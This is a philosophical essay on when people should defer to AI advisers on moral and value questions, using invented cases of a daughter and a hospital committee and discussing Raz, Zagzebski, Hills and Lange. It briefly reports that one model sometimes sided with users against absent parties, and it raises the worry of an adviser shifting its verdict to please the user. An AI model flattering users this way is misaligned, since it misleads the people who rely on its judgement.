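# When to Defer to AI Advisers on Questions of Value

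## Deferring to an adviser: the terms and two cases

Deference, as philosophers use the word, means believing or doing something because another judges it right, without relying on one's own assessment of the reasons. Hardly anyone objects when patients defer to doctors about diagnoses or passengers defer to pilots about the weather. Whether people should defer in the same way about what is good, right or worth wanting is much more contested, and it has become a practical question now that AI systems give answers about such things on request. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of the AI company's own users, classified about 6% of a large sample of conversations as personal guidance. This category included people asking what they themselves should do, but not requests for facts or general opinions.

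In an invented case, Ruth's father is eighty-three, has heart failure and lives alone in the house where he raised her. He has fallen twice since the autumn, and the second time he lay on the kitchen floor until a neighbour came. He wants to stay, and tells Ruth he would rather die on the stairs than live in a care home. His memory comes and goes. Ruth has the legal power to decide where he lives once he can no longer decide for himself, but it is unclear whether he has reached that point. She thinks she ought to move him. She gives an AI adviser the whole history and asks whether she should override his wish, and it tells her that she should not.

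In another invented case, the decision belongs to an institution. A hospital has enough of a scarce drug to treat two of the five patients who need it. The patients differ in age, how likely the drug is to help them and how long they have waited, and one is a nurse who caught the disease at work. A committee of doctors, nurses and lay members asks an AI adviser who should receive the drug. The adviser ranks the patients, and several members would have ranked them differently. Unlike Ruth, who is choosing for one man she knows well, the committee is choosing for strangers and will have to explain its decision to the families of the three who go without.

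### Four ways to use an answer

There are four things Ruth might do with what the adviser tells her, and only the last two are deference.

Ruth might take information from the adviser, such as how often people in her father's condition fall again within a year, what a night carer costs, and what the law requires before anyone may overrule him. She might weigh an argument it offers, for example that her father has known the danger for years and has kept choosing it, so moving him would go against a settled wish. If she thinks this over and finds it convincing, the conclusion is hers, just as it would be if she had found the argument in a novel. She might instead believe the verdict on the adviser's word. In that case the arguments don't change her mind, but she concludes that moving him would be wrong because the adviser, which she takes to be the better judge, has judged it wrong. Or she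 might act on a verdict she does not share, and leave her father at home while still thinking he ought to go.

Weighing an argument and believing a verdict can feel the same. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the adviser withdraws its verdict but not its argument. If Ruth would then give up her opinion, she was deferring.

Belief and action also answer to different kinds of authority. Epistemic authority is the standing of someone whose judgement about what is true gives another person strong reason to believe it; practical authority is the standing of someone whose judgement about what to do settles the matter for another person. An outvoted member of the hospital committee carries out the majority's ranking without coming to think it correct, so for her the vote has practical authority and perhaps no epistemic authority at all. If the committee resolved in advance to adopt whatever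 ranking the adviser returned, it would be giving the adviser the same practical standing that the vote has now. (Whether an authority's judgement replaces one's own reasons or merely joins them is the dispute over pre-emption.)

Two studies of real conversations make nearly the same distinctions. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts people's reliance on AI for subjective personal questions into types that run from offloading beliefs and normative judgements to offloading decisions and actions. It found that such use rose between 2023 and 2026 in 68,000 prompts from public usage data. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, distinguishes users who delegate a moral judgement from users who outsource a value-laden decision or action. Its example is a person deciding whether to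 support a development that would clear a forest. Her beliefs, her values and her action can each go wrong without the other two. An assistant might mislead her about what grows there, press her into ranking economic need above the forest, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

Severe cases in that study are rare, occurring in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though in some of them users told the assistant "you know better than me". The study also measures potential harm rather than deference, which Sharma and colleagues do not regard as bad in itself. Ruth should worry more about how easily a person passes from one use to another without noticing. When 52 volunteers gave Cheng and colleagues their chat histories, many had not realized how much they were using AI in this way, and they expressed dissatisfaction once they saw the analysis. Scientific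 American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* describes an experiment in which people who read a model's moral advice tended to act in line with it more than people who had not read it, but denied that it had swayed them.

Ruth would not be foolish to feel tempted to defer. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* reports a blind comparison in which participants preferred ChatGPT's ethical advice to that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the New York Times, 59.6% of the time. That is evidence about what readers like. Appiah attributed the result to ChatGPT's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average", neither of which would make its advice about Ruth's father right.

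### Testimony and advice

Philosophers say a person relies on testimony when she believes something because somebody told her. In 1999 Karen Jones argued that people can gain moral knowledge this way. Her example is Peter, who is bad at recognising sexism and should, she thinks, take his housemates' word for it. Wiland (1999), reviewing her article, replied that advice is the more revealing notion. Testimony concerns what to believe and advice concerns what to do, so a person can accept a lot of testimony without getting closer to a decision. Ruth could believe, on the adviser's word, that a competent man's wish about where to live outweighs his safety, and still not know whether her father's wish counts as competent on his bad days, or what to do on Monday. If the adviser tells her "Do not override him", that is advice, and to accept it, on Wiland's account, is to "let another person's judgment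 determine how one will act".

Jones (1999), in a reply, granted the difference but classed advice as a kind of testimony. She argued that testimony also leads to action when the hearer has the right background beliefs and values. For example, someone who wants no part in unjust decisions will behave differently once she believes that a decision was just. Jones added that anyone who tells another person what to do here and now, all things considered, must presume to know a great deal about that person's other values. Advice therefore belongs mainly between intimates, whereas testimony can pass between people who barely know each other, provided that the conditions for justified trust hold. She allowed an exception for matters so pressing that an outsider can say what this person should do because anyone should do it.

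This is awkward for an AI adviser in Ruth's case, because it knows her father only through a few pages she wrote when she had already half decided. Anthropic found a related weakness in its own model, which sometimes agreed outright that an absent party was in the wrong when it had only the user's account. The committee is better placed because its question is close to the general one of what any committee in its position ought to do, and the patients' files contain much of the relevant information.

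Jones is right that a piece of advice contains a claim, here that Ruth ought not to override her father. But people can follow advice while doubting its claim, as they do when they go along with a spouse, a lawyer or a majority, so accepting advice is not simply believing that claim. Wiland's distinction is worth keeping because a person can let an adviser decide without believing what the adviser claims.

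Machines may not be able to testify. Bell (2026) notes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that most accounts of testimony require the speaker to intend to communicate something, and that present AI systems probably have no intentions. He proposes treating them as if they were human testifiers, as a scientist uses a model, and carrying over only the conclusions for which the likeness holds. In this report, words such as "adviser", "verdict" and "judgement" apply to AI systems in this as-if sense, with the same limit.

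### Pure and mixed value questions

A value question asks what is good, right or worth wanting, rather than what the facts are or how to reach a given end. Few of the questions people bring to an adviser are purely about value. Suppose Ruth and the adviser agreed on every fact, including the odds of another fall, how her father would fare in a home, and how clearly he understands the choice. They could still disagree about whether his safety justifies overriding him. A question that remains in dispute once the facts are settled is a pure value question. A mixed question also has an evaluative part, but answering it is mostly a matter of settling facts. If the committee has already decided to treat the patients who would gain the most years of life, then "who should get the drug?" is mixed, and nearly all the difficulty is in prognosis. Whether years of life should count for more than time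 spent waiting is a pure value question.

The distinction matters because deference on the factual part is seldom controversial. In *Moral Testimony*, a survey of the debate, Hills (2013) observes that nobody disputes relying on a friend about whether animals can suffer, but that relying on her about whether it is permissible to eat them causes unease. (Hills uses "pure moral testimony" differently, to mean a moral claim that comes without supporting reasons.) However, advisers do not label which parts of their advice are factual, and a ranking arrives as a single list. If the calculation behind it scores a year of life in a wheelchair below a year of life without one, the committee members who believe they are deferring about prognosis are also deferring about the worth of a disabled person's life.

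Deference on a value question makes sense only if the question can have better and worse answers, which some philosophers deny or heavily qualify. Hills points out that deference could be worthwhile even if moral knowledge were impossible, as long as there are moral truths, or at least some moral beliefs are better justified than others. Someone who rejects all of that has no reason to consult an adviser or to trust her own reflection, and ought to give up moral judgement altogether. Moral realists make the stronger claim that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath's observation that if such facts are deep and unobvious, one should expect some people to be better placed than others to find them. Emotivists, who think moral statements express feelings, and relativists, who think their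 truth varies with a person or culture, recognise no such facts. Even so, a relativist can admit that Ruth might misjudge what her own deepest commitments require and that somebody else might see it more clearly. So deference requires only that Ruth can be wrong by a standard that applies to her, and that another judge can be less wrong. Which standard applies will affect what counts as a competent adviser.

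### What a learned system is

Programmers build ordinary software out of rules. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that if a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver, it is because a human specifically programmed it to. He argues that the AI systems his company and its rivals sell are different. They are learned systems, which means their behaviour comes from training on data and feedback, not from rules that their makers wrote and can read.

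In rough outline, engineers train a language model by setting up a structure with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and running an automatic procedure that changes the weights slightly, over and over, until the model predicts a huge body of text well. They then fine-tune it. In the classic method, as Sharma and colleagues outline it, a second model learns which answers people prefer, and its scores are used as a reward to adjust the first model further. Developers now often add training examples generated from a document describing the behaviour they want. The document records what the developers intended, but it is not part of the model, so reading it does not show whether the model learned that behaviour.

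Nobody writes a rule at any stage for weighing an old man's wishes against his safety. Any tendency the adviser has to favour one over the other is spread across its weights. Publishing the weights would not reveal that tendency, because a single answer takes so many simple arithmetic operations that following the calculation explains almost nothing, as the anthropologist Webb Keane and the engineer Ambuj Tewari argue in an article summarised by Financiarul's *De ce poate fi privit ChatGPT ca o autoritate*. Researchers have begun to identify recognisable concepts among the numbers. Amodei reported in 2025 that they had found more than 30 million in one medium-sized model, and thought that even a small model might hold a billion.

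Developers mostly learn about their systems by watching them. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that developers are less designing a model's specific behaviours than "growing it"; the laboratories then set it tasks and see what it does. But nobody has tested the situation in her father's kitchen, almost certainly, so Ruth needs to know about a disposition, a stable tendency to act in a certain way across both tested and untested situations.

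### Three conditions

Long before AI advisers existed, philosophers worked out when it is reasonable to defer to another person's judgement, and three conditions recur in their work.

The condition of recognised limits, from the philosophy of moral testimony, is met when the person deferring knows where her judgement is worse than the adviser's and the adviser signals where its judgement becomes unreliable. Demonstrated competence, from the literature on expertise and epistemic authority, requires that she have access to evidence that the adviser judges well on questions of this kind. Good will, from the philosophy of trust, requires that concern for her and for what is right govern the advice, or that something else have the same effect on it.

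An adviser can satisfy one of these and fail another. Ruth is exhausted and frightened, so she may have excellent grounds for doubting her own judgement, but those grounds are not evidence that the adviser's is better. An adviser might also judge such cases superbly but be built by a company that earns a commission on home-care contracts. Its competence would make it more dangerous to her, because it could identify exactly which considerations would persuade her to keep her father at home. She could still rely on it, in the sense of planning on the basis that it will behave as expected, but she would have no reason to trust it.

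## When an adviser's judgement may replace one's own

Even if an adviser met all three conditions, Ruth would still have her own opinion about her father. It is not obvious whether she should set it aside and go by the adviser's verdict alone, or keep it and weigh the verdict heavily against it. The best-known case for setting it aside comes from legal philosophy. In *The Problem of Authority*, Joseph Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to another's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that authorities earn their standing by helping people do what they already had reason to do. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, summarises this as the idea that letting someone else decide makes you more likely to do what you ought to do anyway. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, note that Raz often has the state in view but means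 the account to apply generally, so it should apply to Ruth.

### Raz's account, thesis by thesis

Raz's dependence thesis, as quoted in Himma (2007), *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, requires an authority's directives to rest, among other things, on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. For Ruth these include her father's danger, his wish to stay, the state of his mind and what she owes him. An adviser that steered families away from care homes to save a health service money would breach the thesis, even if its advice happened to suit her father. Raz means reasons that apply to a person whether or not she is aware of them, so an adviser could rest its verdict on something that never occurred to Ruth, such as the possibility that one of her father's heart drugs is making him fall.

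According to Raz's normal justification thesis, a person normally has authority over someone who would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to her by accepting that person's directives as binding and trying to follow them than by trying to follow those reasons directly. (Raz says "normally" because people sometimes accept an authority on other grounds, such as to express membership of a group.) The thesis compares two ways for a particular person to decide what to do, so authority varies by person and subject. In Raz's example, a pharmacologist has no reason to defer to the law about which drugs are safe, though she should defer to it on other matters. A social worker who had handled two hundred cases like Ruth's might do no better by following the adviser, in which case the adviser would have authority over Ruth but not over the social worker.

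The test is how well Ruth does by following the adviser, which depends on more than how much the adviser knows. If she describes her father inaccurately, even a superb judge may give her the wrong answer.

Raz holds that an authority's decision pre-empts the reasons on which it depends, which means that it replaces them instead of being weighed alongside them. Star and Delmas give the example of a driver who lets a speed limit settle how fast she may go instead of working out the highest safe speed herself. If the adviser has weighed Ruth's father's two falls against his wish and decided in favour of the wish, Ruth should not use the falls again as a reason to move him, because the verdict already includes them and she would be counting them twice. She may still act on reasons that the verdict does not include, for example if her father left the gas on last night, after she wrote her account.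 She may also keep thinking about the falls, provided that her thoughts don't affect what she does.

Finally, the independence condition limits the account to matters on which it is better to comply with one's reasons than to decide for oneself. Star and Delmas call Raz's wording a little unclear, but the idea is familiar. Many people, for example, would rather choose their own spouse than have an expert choose a slightly better one.

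In the father case, Raz's condition protects the father more than it protects Ruth. A competent man should decide for himself where he spends his last years, even if he decides badly. But Ruth is choosing for somebody else. If she insists on deciding alone and gets it wrong, he is the one who gets hurt, so the value of deciding for herself is a much weaker excuse for deciding badly. He might still reasonably mind that his daughter had let a machine decide. Raz's condition gives no way to weigh that complaint against the gain from a better decision, so two people who accepted the rest of his account could still disagree about Ruth.

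### Habits, and the right to direct

To allow for an authority's mistakes, Raz exempts people from authority in areas where they are expert and lets them disregard an error so clear that they can see it without going through the underlying reasoning. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, argues that these exceptions leave out a large middle range of errors, which he calls suspicious.

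In one of Quigley's examples, a government has sensibly divided its territory into districts during a pandemic and forbidden travel between them. A citizen's relative is suffering without proper care a few streets away, across a boundary. The citizen has no expertise in pandemics, and the line had to go somewhere, but it is hard to believe that the officials who drew it had any superior insight into whether this person should cross this street. His other main example is the early advice from the US Centers for Disease Control that masks were useful for medical staff but not for the general public. Readers with no medical training could see that this made little sense, although they could not be certain it was wrong.

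In such cases a person has to work out whether the authority still holds over her. To do that she must think through the reasons that the authority is supposed to exclude, so pre-emption fails just when she needs guidance. Ruth could easily be in this position. Suppose she reads in the adviser's answer that her father never wavered, but she remembers a spring evening when he asked what the home near her house was like. She is no expert on the care of the old, but she knows one thing that makes the answer look doubtful.

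Quigley would replace Raz's exclusion of reasons with a habit of obedience, by which he means a disposition that is automatic but can be interrupted. Most people drive to work without deliberating about the route, but when they see road works they start deliberating and can weigh any consideration again. He argues that such a habit does better than exclusion by Raz's own standard, because it saves the same effort in ordinary cases and allows deliberation in suspicious ones.

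This works well for traffic law but is less convincing for advisers. Habits form by repetition and become unconscious, and a person interrupts one only when something seems odd. Road works are visible, but a fluent answer that leaves something out looks much like one that doesn't. Quigley grants that any habit can become too entrenched. Ruth will also decide about her father only once, so she can have a habit of consulting the adviser but no habit formed by deciding cases like this one.

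Himma has a simpler objection. He sees no reason for Ruth to surrender the freedom to act on her own assessment if she can get the benefit of the adviser's judgement by giving it great weight. He points to patients with cancer or AIDS who check their doctors' advice against recent research. They may accept the advice in most cases where it conflicts with their own view, but they only need to weigh it heavily to do that. He allows that a person might rightly let an adviser's judgement replace her own in two extreme cases, if she knew that the adviser was infallible and sincere, or if she knew that she was hopeless at judging such matters, since second-guessing would then do more harm than good. He admits that how often people are that bad at judging is an empirical question.

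He also denies that knowing better gives anyone a right to direct others. Even if Ruth were fully justified in accepting the adviser's verdicts, it would not follow that the adviser had a right to rule her. Star and Delmas report a related objection from Stephen Darwall, for whom practical authority includes the standing to make demands and hold people to account. Someone whose foot you are stepping on has that standing, but superior knowledge alone does not confer it. Star and Delmas themselves side with Raz on what they take to be Darwall's strongest criticism. The point matters little for Ruth, who can let the adviser decide without owing it obedience and is free to change her mind. It matters more for the committee, because its decisions affect families who never agreed to consult the adviser, and the standing to decide for others needs a separate justification.

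### From action to belief

In *A vallási autoritás modern kori védelme* (2023), the Hungarian translation of a 2016 article on religious authority, Linda Zagzebski extends Raz's account from what a person should do to what a person should believe. On her principle, another person's belief has authority for me if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what they believe than by trying to work the matter out myself. I should then believe it because they do, and their belief replaces my own reasons.

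Zagzebski argues that deference of this kind does not betray one's autonomy. She starts from the premise that each person is the highest authority over himself or herself. Someone who directs her own life has ends, including truth, and wants to reach them in the best way. If the best way is to rely on somebody else's judgement, then she has reason to do so as someone who directs her own life. Zagzebski applies this to moral questions too. She criticises a logic textbook by Patrick Hurley for teaching that an appeal to any philosopher or religious leader on abortion is weak because people disagree so sharply about such things. She objects that Hurley never considers that somebody might have authority on moral questions.

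She is right that disagreement does not prove that all judges are equally good. But it does make the good ones harder to identify, and her principle depends entirely on identifying them. She acknowledges this in two qualifications. If the supposed authority is only slightly more likely to be right, I may be less sure of its superiority than I am of my own opinion, and deferring may be unwise. If several authorities contradict each other and I cannot rank them, it may be reasonable to suspend judgement or to fall back on other reasons. The committee could run into the second problem within minutes by giving the same five files to two different AI systems.

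### The track-record argument

Himma proposed keeping one's own judgement while giving the adviser's great weight. Raz argued that this must do worse than pre-emption, and Zagzebski applies his argument to belief. The argument is easiest to follow with numbers.

Suppose you and an adviser answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The adviser gets 90 right and you get 70 right. Your errors are independent, so the adviser is equally likely to be wrong on the questions you get right and the ones you get wrong. The answers are then distributed as follows.

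| | You are right | You are wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser is right | 63 | 27 | 90 |
| Adviser is wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

You disagree in 34 cases, and the adviser is right in 27 of them. If you always follow it, you get 90 correct answers. If you override it every time you disagree, you gain 7 and lose 27, which leaves you at your own 70. Giving the adviser extra weight without always following it does not obviously help. Suppose you override it in half of the disagreements, chosen without regard to who is right. You can then expect about 80 correct answers, and you reach 90 only by letting its judgement replace yours. Raz's reasoning is that you match the authority's record where you follow it and are left with your own, worse record where you don't.

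The total evidence view treats the adviser's judgement as a weighty reason to be added to your others. Its defenders can use the same figures in reply, because you can choose when to override the adviser by how sure you are. Suppose you hold out in only 6 of the 34 disagreements, the ones where you are very sure, and you are right in 5. You gain 5 correct answers and lose 1, so the total rises from 90 to 94. Quigley makes the general point that Raz's argument assumes there is no other relevant information. Extra information is what makes people surer in some cases than in others. He suggests disobeying only above a high level of confidence, say 0.75, to allow for one's own bias.

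The arithmetic is sound, but the gain depends on your being able to tell which 6 cases to override. You are right in only 7 of the 34 disagreements, or about 21%. To break even, your overrides must be right half the time, and to reach 94 they must be right five times in six. That means feeling very sure in 5 of the 7 cases where you are right and in only 1 of the 27 where you are wrong. You would have to feel very sure about nineteen times as often when you are right as when you are wrong. If your certainty had no connection with being right, the same 6 overrides would lower the total to between 86 and 87.

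Some people have that kind of certainty about some things. A nurse on the committee who has watched a patient fail to absorb a drug may know that the prognosis in the file is too hopeful. Ruth's certainty is more questionable because it comes partly from the thought of her father on the kitchen floor. Whether he ought to stay or go, that image would make her just as sure.

Both sides of the dispute can accept another use for your own opinion. Even if you never override the adviser, comparing your answers tells you how confident to be. When you agree, the shared answer is right in 63 cases out of 66, or about 95%. When you disagree, the adviser's answer is right about 79% of the time. A committee could therefore reread the files of the patients on whom it and the adviser disagree. You could also suspend judgement whenever you disagree, which would cut your errors from 10 to 3. But that would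 leave a third of the questions unanswered, and some decisions can't wait, since Ruth's father needs somewhere to live even while the question is open.

### Deference and accuracy

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) supports total evidence views by citing a formal model that nearly vindicates pre-emption but ultimately departs from it. In the model, a person's confidence in a claim is a number between 0 and 1, and the only aim is to get that number as close as possible to the truth. An adviser is an authority for Ruth on a claim if she judges that its number is likely to be more accurate than hers would be without the adviser. Complete deference means adopting the adviser's number. If the adviser is 0.9 confident that overriding her father would be wrong, she becomes 0.9 confident too, whether she started at 0.1 or at 0.8.

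On these definitions, the score of 94 is no objection to deference. If you can identify the questions on which you do better than the adviser, it was never your authority on those questions, and you should keep deferring to it on the rest. This is a fair reply, but you still have the difficulty of finding out where the adviser's authority stops.

The model allows one exception, for people who hold evidence that the authority lacks. An amateur detective who finds a clue unknown to the police should ideally believe what the chief inspector would believe if she had the clue as well. But he may not be able to tell which way the clue points, because that depends on everything else in her files. An AI adviser has an advantage over the inspector here, because Ruth can add the evening in spring to her account and ask again. This helps only if the adviser revises its verdict because of the new fact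 and not because she seems to want it to.

Critics of pre-emption describe a trusted doctor who one day prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, which the patient surely should not take. On the accuracy-based defence, she can refuse them, because the rule requires only that she either defer to the doctor or stop regarding him as an authority on this point. If she was 99% confident in his superior judgement but 99.9999% confident that nobody should take so many pills, she should revise her opinion of the doctor. A committee whose adviser told it to treat the patients with the richest families could dismiss the advice on the same ground. Ruth has no conviction that firm about whether her father should move, so she could not dismiss advice about it in this way.

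Up to this point the model supposes that she is certain the adviser is the better judge. Nobody should be, and once she is less than certain she should mix the two opinions in proportion:

new confidence = (adviser's confidence × probability that it is the better judge) + (own confidence × probability that it is not).

Suppose that Ruth begins at 0.3 and the adviser is at 0.9. If she thinks it 99% likely that the adviser is the better judge, she ends at about 0.89, which is as good as complete deference. At 80% she ends at 0.78, and at 50% she ends at 0.6. The total evidence view is therefore correct in principle, because her own opinion always counts for something, while pre-emption is nearly correct in practice for patients and their doctors. (The formula assumes that she has no evidence the adviser lacks.)

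Whether to defer to an adviser on value questions depends almost entirely on that probability, which the model does not supply. The model also applies only to claims that are determinately true or false, so an emotivist could not use it, and a relativist would first have to say whose standard fixes the truth about Ruth's father. Because it measures only accuracy, it gives no weight to understanding why he should stay.

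### Deference to AI as one reason among others

Lange applies the dispute to AI systems. He focuses on expert domains such as medical imaging and finance, where there is evidence that some systems outperform people, and argues that such systems can be epistemic authorities even if they have no beliefs. He then describes two ways to respond to them. According to AI pre-emptionism, the output of a recognised authority should replace the user's independent reasons for or against a proposition. According to total evidence AI deference, the user should treat the output as one reason among others and weigh it together with her own.

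Lange raises three objections to pre-emptionism, all familiar from the debate about human experts, and argues that AI makes each of them worse. First, human authorities are fallible and may overlook something that a layperson knows. Users of a machine with an impressive record are inclined to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account, so they defer more than they would to a person. Second, deference can entrench people in a corrupt community whose authorities they have learned to trust. Lange fears that AI systems will shape what people see and believe without their noticing, and that these systems lack the hesitation and visible incoherence by which people catch a bad expert. Third, pre-emption requires people to give up their own grounds for belief. A doctor who defers to an opaque diagnostic system abandons her own reasoning and gets none to replace it.

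Not all of these objections apply to Ruth. The complaint about opaque outputs fits an image classifier better than it fits her adviser, which gives her several paragraphs of reasons and can express doubt, although those reasons may not describe what actually produced the verdict. The worry about assumed completeness applies fully, since she gave the adviser what she thought was the whole history. A pre-emptionist could answer that a user who wrongly thinks a machine infallible has misjudged the machine. The theory is about how to treat a real authority, and it does not require her to be credulous about which machines are authorities. She would also be misled if she weighed an overrated machine's output along with her other reasons.

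In place of pre-emption Lange offers a working rule. The user should defer to a recognised authority unless one of four things is true:

- the proposition lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

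In any of these cases she withholds her deference or reconsiders it.

Lange claims three advantages for this account. Experts would keep their skills because they would have to stay alert for the four exceptions, though whether deferring erodes moral skill in particular is a further question. Human oversight would have a justification based on knowledge, besides the usual ones of responsibility and autonomy, because somebody has to notice when an exception applies. The account also explains why distrust of an AI system can be rational when the system has a poor record or its makers have not shown that it is reliable. This third advantage seems the most secure, although a careful pre-emptionist can claim it as well, because she too defers only to systems that have been shown to be reliable. The first is less certain because watching for exceptions takes skill, so the rule may protect the skills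 of people who already have them but do little to help others develop them. Lange infers this benefit from the form of the rule and does not measure what happens to people who follow it.

A user who cannot assess the reasons can still make some use of the rule's exceptions. Suppose Ruth is too tired and frightened to judge whether her father's wish outweighs the danger to him. She could notice that a second adviser disagrees, but she would have to take somebody's word that it was comparably reliable. Bias and recurring errors show up over many cases, and she has only one. New evidence is the exception she can use best, because she knows things about her father that she did not write down, and she can report them without knowing how much they ought to count.

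The first exception causes more trouble. Nobody has validated an adviser on when to override a failing parent, as hospitals validate systems for reading scans, so under the rule she should not defer to one. Lange would probably accept this, since he thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities. But she must then rely on her own judgement, which is by assumption poor, even though an unvalidated adviser's might be better. The weighted formula does compare the two, but it requires a probability that she has no good way to estimate.

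If somebody validated the adviser and no exception applied, then under Lange's rule she should defer. She could call the verdict a contributory reason, but she would do what a pre-emptionist would do, because she has no reliable judgement of her own to weigh against it. Himma's second exception leads to the same result. The total evidence view improves on pre-emption only for people whose own judgement is sometimes good enough to correct the adviser, and who can tell when it is.

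## Whether deferring on moral questions is wrong in itself

The case for letting an adviser's judgement replace one's own has so far rested on accuracy. But many philosophers think there is something wrong with deferring about right and wrong even when it produces the right answer. Most of the usual complaints about deference look weak in Karen Jones's example of Peter, who in her view should believe his housemates about sexism, so it is a good place to begin.

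### Peter and his housemates

In Jones's example, Peter has lived for two years in a cooperative house that admits new members only by unanimous vote. Women in the house have several times turned down men they thought sexist. Peter is committed to opposing sexism, but on his own he recognises only its crudest forms. He can sometimes see a subtler case once someone has explained it, but he can't apply the lesson to the next one. When he can't see what the women see, he thinks it would be irresponsible to take their word. He decides that the threat of a veto is making the house's decisions unjust, and he moves out.

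Peter comes close to meeting all three conditions for reasonable deference. He knows where his own judgement fails. He has evidence that the women are competent, because in some past cases he later saw for himself that they were right. After two years in the same house, he should also have some idea whether they would call a man sexist just to keep him out. In Wiland's variation on the story, the housemate also indicates the limits of her judgement by saying that the candidate seemed a bit sexist, though not so plainly that she could be sure.

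Many readers think Peter should take the women's word, in large part because they have to live with the man he lets in if he refuses to defer and is wrong. Hills reports wide agreement that adults may trust moral testimony when, like Peter, they have good reason to think their own judgement too biased or flawed.

Wiland, reviewing Jones, doubted that Peter would be deferring on a moral question. If treating people differently by sex is wrong unless something special justifies it, Peter needs only a nonmoral fact from the women, that this man treats men and women differently, and can draw the moral conclusion himself. Jones (1999), in *Reply to Wiland*, answered that almost all our norms for dealing with one another vary with gender, so Peter can't draw that conclusion from a general rule against differences. She seems right. A man who holds doors for women and a man who talks over them both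 treat women differently, and Peter can't tell which differences are demeaning.

The women may also have learned something from experience that Peter could not get by thinking harder. Some philosophers hold that marginalised people are better placed to judge their own mistreatment. Chamberlain (2024), in *Moral testimony and epistemic privilege*, argues that even philosophers, whose work demands a critical stance, should start from trust when they discuss that mistreatment with marginalised people. Believing the women may have a further benefit. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, notes that some defenders of moral deference value it because it fosters trust between people who are close and empowers people whose word others unfairly discount.

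Peter is therefore an imperfect model for someone consulting an AI adviser. The adviser's training text may include thousands of women's accounts of sexism, but the adviser has not experienced sexism, and believing the adviser does not make up for anyone having been ignored.

### Acting for the right reasons

Hills, the best-known critic of moral deference, allows exceptions like Peter but thinks that deferring usually falls short of a moral ideal. Her argument runs as follows:

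1. An action has moral worth only if the person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
2. To act for those reasons, she must understand why the action is right.
3. Testimony does not normally pass on understanding.
4. So a right action that rests only on testimony normally lacks moral worth.

Kant compared two shopkeepers who give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and held that only the first man's action has moral worth. Hills adds a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. His motives may be good, but he did not act for the reasons that make the action right.

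She uses "understanding" to mean a set of abilities. A person who understands why something is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the reason, give the reason for the conclusion, and do both in similar cases. Ruth would understand why she should not override her father if she could also say whether the same would hold had he forgotten falling. The adviser can tell her the reason in a sentence, but she has to develop these abilities by practice.

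Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, reject the second premise. A worker may learn from a colleague that solidarity with the rest of the union is a reason to strike now. She may not see why solidarity outweighs the reasons against striking, and she might misjudge a slightly different dispute. But she still knows what the reason is, and Jones and Schroeter think she can strike for the sake of solidarity and not just because her colleague told her to. Similarly, Ruth could learn from the adviser that her father's wish decides the matter, and leave him at home out of respect for that wish.

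Hills could reply that Ruth's respect depends on what the adviser tells her. If it had said that his safety was decisive, she would have moved him out of equally sincere concern for his safety. Ruth can name and care about her reason, but she cannot tell whether it is the right one. That seems to me enough for a decent motive, but not for the kind of understanding Hills describes.

Jones and Schroeter are less interested in anyone's moral merit than in how groups make decisions. They describe a committee that is appointing a philosopher and includes a Dean from another field. The philosophers cannot get him to see why their candidate's work is the best, so he threatens to block the appointment because he could not in good conscience endorse a judgement he does not share. He thinks he is being responsible, but Jones and Schroeter think he is obstructing the decision by trusting himself too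 much, on the principle "convince me, or you must be wrong". They also doubt that moral competence is a single ability. Someone who judges well about justice in public institutions may judge badly about justice within a family, and people in dominant positions are especially likely to miss such gaps in their own competence.

A lay member of the hospital committee who defers to a nurse about what patients find degrading would be doing what the Dean should have done. The comparison fails if every member takes an AI adviser's ranking on trust, because then no one on the committee can answer questions about it. The philosophers on the Dean's committee could answer questions about the work because they understood why it was good.

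Hardly anyone denies the third premise, that testimony is a poor way to pass on understanding, and Jones and Schroeter accept it too. Some philosophers hold that understanding why something is wrong is the same as knowing why it is wrong, which would make understanding easier to pass on. Hills answers that even those who treat know-how as a kind of knowledge admit that it is hard to teach by telling.

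The philosopher Paulina Sliwa, whose view Hills summarises, denies that there is anything wrong with trusting moral testimony. She thinks the examples used to suggest otherwise are misleading. A man who has to ask whether he may kill innocent people is alarming because he did not already know, and we should be glad that he asked. Ordinary moral advice is not alarming in this way. If a woman is unsure whether to tell an old friend what she thinks of his novel, she may ask someone whose tact she admires and follow the advice, and few people would think less of her. Hills can accept part of this, since she regards talking a problem through as an exercise of understanding. She and Sliwa disagree about the case where the woman follows the advice without being given any reasons for it.

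Even if the first premise is true, it may be only a weak reason not to defer. Knutzen reports David Enoch's argument that people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, which gives them a strong reason to defer whenever they reasonably believe that deferring will make their moral beliefs more accurate. On the earlier figures of 90 and 70 right answers in 100, if a hundred daughters like Ruth each decide alone, they can expect to make the wrong decision for twenty more fathers than if they had all deferred. It is hard to see how the moral worth of the daughters' actions could compensate those men. If Harman (2019), in *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far*, is correct that a false moral belief does not make a wrongdoer blameless, the daughters also cannot excuse themselves by saying that they did what they thought was right.

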